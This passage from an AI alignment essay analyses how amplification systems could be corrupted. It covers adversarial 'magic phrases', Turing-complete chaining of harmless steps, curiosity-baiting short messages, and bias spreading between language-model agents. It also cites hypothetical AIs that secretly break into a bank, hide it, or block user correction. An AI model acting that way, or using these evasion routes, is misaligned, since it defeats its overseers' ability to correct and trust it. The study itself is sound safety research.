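William Saunders examined this stricter design in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which distinguishes two kinds of answerer. A *high-bandwidth* answerer has between fifteen minutes and a day for a task and reads as much as he can in that time. A *low-bandwidth* answerer may only receive inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the questions and the replies he receives, but he can pass on other material without looking at it.

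Hugh is a high-bandwidth answerer, since he reads pages of reports and thinks for two weeks. Saunders accepts that corruption of one copy in such a system could easily spread. According to Saunders, Christiano expects this to happen after enough rounds of amplification and places most of his hope in low-bandwidth answerers. Christiano also thinks it may be possible to train a safe final model even if the people who supervise it are vulnerable.

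Saunders warns that the two designs are easy to confuse. A hierarchy of careful people who read one another's reports sounds workable because it is familiar. Someone might then count Christiano's optimism as further support for it, although most of that optimism concerns the other, much stranger design.

The table gives Saunders's rough conversion of Christiano's two numbers into kinds of input.

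| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A picture in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Udell puts the safe length at about six common English words, which he takes to be Christiano's view. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁸ strings of six words. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take nearly a trillion years. But few of these strings make sense. If ten words of typical English have about 10⁸ possibilities, six words have fewer than 100,000, and one person could read those in a few months.

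An attacker could write nonsense instead of typical English, though. Developers would have to block unusual strings automatically or trust that they are harmless, and Udell suspects that some might be harmful.

The limit must also apply to everything an answerer sees during his task. If he reads ten replies, each from a tested set of 10⁸ messages, there are 10⁸⁰ possible combinations. Testing each message alone gives little evidence of what ten of them might do together.

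If a set of inputs is small enough to test, developers could also write down the person's answer to each one and replace the person with a table. Saunders argues that nobody should therefore expect low-bandwidth answerers to manage a task that a huge number of copies of such a table couldn't. He concludes that people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn their method. This gives up much of the original appeal of HCH, which was that it would use a person's good sense without anyone having to spell it out.

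### Reading a sentence without seeing it

Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for working under such limits. Its messages contain a little text and references to other messages or answerers. An answerer might receive "Would [1] achieve [2] at a lower cost than [3]?" without knowing what the numbers stand for. They can open a reference, create a new answerer, send a message or reply. Reading something or sending a message uses up part of a fixed budget, and they must reply when it runs out.

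Christiano tests the idea on a *magic phrase*. Suppose an answerer fails badly whenever he sees the words "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can write a rule against the phrase, and the system has to protect him without finding out what the danger is.

Under meta-execution, he would receive something like "the string with the list of characters [x]". He has other copies divide the string into words, and each word goes to a separate copy who can answer questions about it. He now has "the sentence with the list of words [x]". By asking further questions, he turns this into a statement that someone lacks a certain property, namely doing a certain activity, so the group understands the sentence without any one copy reading it.

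Handling a thousand-word message this way would be very slow, so Christiano would split it in stages. One round of amplification deals with whole sentences and the next with words, which means the system takes the most care over the smallest tasks.

The answerers could still produce the phrase themselves while they discuss what the sentence means. Christiano proposes that they choose their wording partly at random. If each of the phrase's three words can be expressed in ten natural ways, an attacker who forces the group to express this thought gets the exact phrase only one time in a thousand. The attacker would have to create a situation in which the group uses the phrase often despite trying to vary its language.

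The dangerous phrase could still appear by accident. If the answerers express the thought a thousand times in a long computation, there is about a 63% chance that the phrase appears at least once. Christiano would handle such accidents by majority vote, which works well when failures are rare and random. If the phrase were something as common as "one more", he thinks the person would be too fragile to use.

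Random rewording is a good defence against messages that work only in one exact form. It would stop the prompts in the chain experiments that relied on word-for-word copying. It should do little against a mood or a framing, which people reproduce in their own words. In the same experiments, several ideologies kept spreading at the same rate while their wording and even their content changed. Random rewording also creates new versions of an idea, and readers may pass on the most persuasive ones.

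Christiano's example of a *broken intuition* is harder to deal with, because splitting the question can't remove it. A person makes some judgements in twenty seconds and can't explain how. Most may be sound, but a thought experiment about simulations and torture might frighten him into an irrational answer. An adversary could then build an argument that depends on this one judgement.

The group can still change the argument around it. Suppose a question can be worded in twenty equivalent ways, and Hugh misjudges it in three of them. An attacker who controls the wording can make him fail every time. If the group picks the wording at random, he fails 15% of the time, and a majority vote over three such attempts fails about 6% of the time. But if he misjudges the question in most of the wordings, a majority vote fails more often than a single attempt. Christiano thinks that if an intuition survives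 every such test, it is no longer clear why we should call it a weakness. He makes a similar argument about arguments that pass every review.

### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

A system can do something dangerous even if every message in it is safe to read. In 2018, Christiano offered a prize for criticisms of his approach, and one entrant pointed out that meta-execution appears to be *Turing complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A harmful input could therefore act as a program. One answerer looks up a symbol, another compares two numbers and a third writes down the result, and together they run the attacker's program without any of them seeing anything alarming.

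The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack on ordinary software. The attacker makes the computer run fragments of the existing program in a new order, without adding any code. General-purpose systems tend to become Turing complete by accident, so a system flexible enough to answer all kinds of questions would probably be vulnerable to a similar attack.

Such an input might not be easy to find, because the answerers are trying to answer a question, and one of them may ask why they are following a stranger's instructions. But Saunders added that they may be less likely to notice this if each sees very little. The limits that protect individuals could therefore make the system as a whole easier to misuse.

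Reasonable-sounding questions can lead to harm even if nobody plans it. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks, "What does the user want?" and then, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The first answer is only an approximation, but in answering the second question the group pursues it as if it were exact. A plan that scores well on the approximation may include stopping the user from correcting it. Christiano would instead ask what to do *given that* the first answer is the group's best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check with the user.

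The pieces must also be combined into a recommendation that the donor who asked how to invest $100,000 can read. If copies of Hugh assemble it from references without anyone reading the whole, it could contain a persuasive argument that no answerer has evaluated. Christiano's design breaks the output down into simple questions about each character. This protects the answerers, but the donor still reads the whole recommendation.

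### Short messages that lead to longer ones

A commenter on Udell's paper noted another way around a length limit. A short message can get its reader to ask for more, even if it doesn't convert him by itself. For example, "Estimates all share one hidden flaw" is only six words, but a conscientious reader would want to know what the flaw is.

If each message is limited to six words, a reader must take in 50 messages to get through a 300-word argument. With a 90% chance of asking for the next piece each time, he reaches the end in only about one case in 200. With a 99% chance, he finishes 60% of the time. The limit therefore protects well against arguments that readers can easily put down, but much less against those that make them curious. Capping the length of each message still lets a reader collect the pieces, which a true low-bandwidth answerer couldn't do, because everything he has seen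 counts towards his limit.

Some ideas already fit within the limit. "Ask everyone about institutions; warn readers" is also six words long, and it contains the whole instruction that captured the tree in the charity example. It should persuade fewer people without its argument. But a single sentence in the instructions was enough to make many of Vaid's agents cheat, so keeping questions short doesn't guarantee that ideas won't spread.

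For ideas this short, a limit may help them spread. An answerer who used to read ten pages of 300 words would need 500 six-word replies to read as much text. In the spread model, stopping the idea would then require the chance of infection from one reply to stay below 0.002 instead of 0.1. But each reply would also get much less of his attention. If that lowered the chance of infection by a factor of 50 or more, as it might, the limit wouldn't help the idea spread.

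Udell expects length limits to help, since he finds it very hard to see how six common words could change a thoughtful researcher's values. This is a good argument about attacks, but a self-propagating idea can spread without changing the researcher's values, as long as it changes what the researcher mentions next.

### What people can't do in pieces

Wei Dai proposed translation as a task that can't be split up well. A good translator knows far more than he can explain, and he can use that knowledge only when he sees a whole sentence, so the translation gets worse if each copy sees only a word or two. Christiano accepts this but would still split tasks. After enough rounds, he writes, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions.

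Christiano hopes that such a system could still get the abilities it lacked from outside, for example by learning to consult human translators safely. He also thinks that some tasks that look indivisible can be divided. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argued about what a picture showed. One debater might say it was a cat because it had pointed ears, and that an ear was pointed because two lines met at 60 degrees. If they still disagreed about a single pixel, the judge could look at it. Christiano believes the honest player can win this game quite easily, which would mean that small questions can settle what a picture shows.

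A participant in the discussion of *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* replied that this works only when people can say how the alternatives differ. Most people can tell apart two acquaintances who look alike, but few could list the differences from memory, so an honest debater would have nothing to point to.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that splitting could also damage the qualities meant to make the system safe. A corrigible answerer is honest and helpful towards the person they serve, and willing to be corrected. Dai thinks this requires forming a picture of that person, working out what an ambiguous request means, and weighing the request against the person's values while leaving the person in control. Much of this depends on judgement that nobody can put into words. An answerer who sees only fragments will take requests too literally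 and often won't notice when they are ambiguous.

Dai gives the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly breaks into a bank because it doesn't realise that its user would object. Christiano counts this as incompetence, which he expects a reasonably capable system to avoid. He would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the break-in so that the user couldn't correct it. He hopes to find a small core of reasoning that never works against its user in this way and becomes more competent as developers amplify it. He agrees that such a core couldn't reliably detect ambiguity at first.

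Saunders suggests that people could prepare for this. The relevant test is whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could train a person and his assistants to spot an ambiguity, not whether one person can spot it in fifteen minutes. Dai replied that with such small inputs, the training would amount to telling people to carry out a hand-written algorithm. Christiano sees advantages even then, because amplification might turn a correct but very slow algorithm into a fast one, and people can express more than hand-written code can, even when they see very little.

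Dai thinks using outside experts only shifts the problem to them. If the system learns from them in large pieces, it could learn from experts whom an attack has corrupted. If it learns in small pieces, it misses the tacit knowledge they were meant to provide. Saunders is unsure whether any amount of information is both small enough to be safe and large enough to be useful.

Commenters on Saunders's post discussed a compromise in which developers could run a small high-bandwidth tree, ask it to design the rules for a low-bandwidth system, and then use only that system. If one answerer in 10¹⁸ met an attack, a tree of 10¹⁵ answerers would have about a 0.1% chance of meeting one, while a tree of 10²⁰ would meet about a hundred. The smaller tree would therefore be fairly safe, provided it was capable enough to design the rules. But if something did corrupt the tree, it might hide harmful text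 in the rules, and that text could corrupt the people who checked them. A mood that Hugh brings with him would also influence the rules, whatever the size of the tree.

### Experiments on dividing the work

Christiano thought many of these disputes would become clearer with practice, because people can try meta-execution without any AI. He spent part of a summer using it in a programming project. This made him considerably more optimistic that the approach could improve security, but he was ambivalent about it as a practical way to automate programming. Later he concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

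Ought passed programming puzzles along a line of people, and the results suggested that people struggle to continue one another's thinking. In 2020, Ought reported an experiment closer to meta-execution. Its staff wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants could expose some false claims by picking out implausible steps, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

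This is a bad sign for security amplification, because film reviews are much easier than moral philosophy. But the participants were ordinary people with brief instructions, while Hugh could have months of training. The disagreement also suggests that many of their mistakes weren't shared, so voting could correct them.

The early machine-learning tests of iterated amplification don't help much here, because a hand-written program did the splitting, which is the part in doubt.

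In Vaid's recent tests with language models, the influence of an accepted cheat mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. But in another recent language-model experiment, by Weckbecker and colleagues, a planted bias spread through text unrelated to it, so restricting the content of hand-overs may fail to catch a bias that shortening them would weaken.

To test the defence directly, researchers could give the same questions to trees of language models with different length limits, plant an idea in a few of the lowest answers and count how often it reached the top. They would also have to record how many questions the trees answered correctly without a planted idea, because a six-word limit that stopped the warning about institutions would be of little use if the tree could no longer work out what a mosquito net costs.
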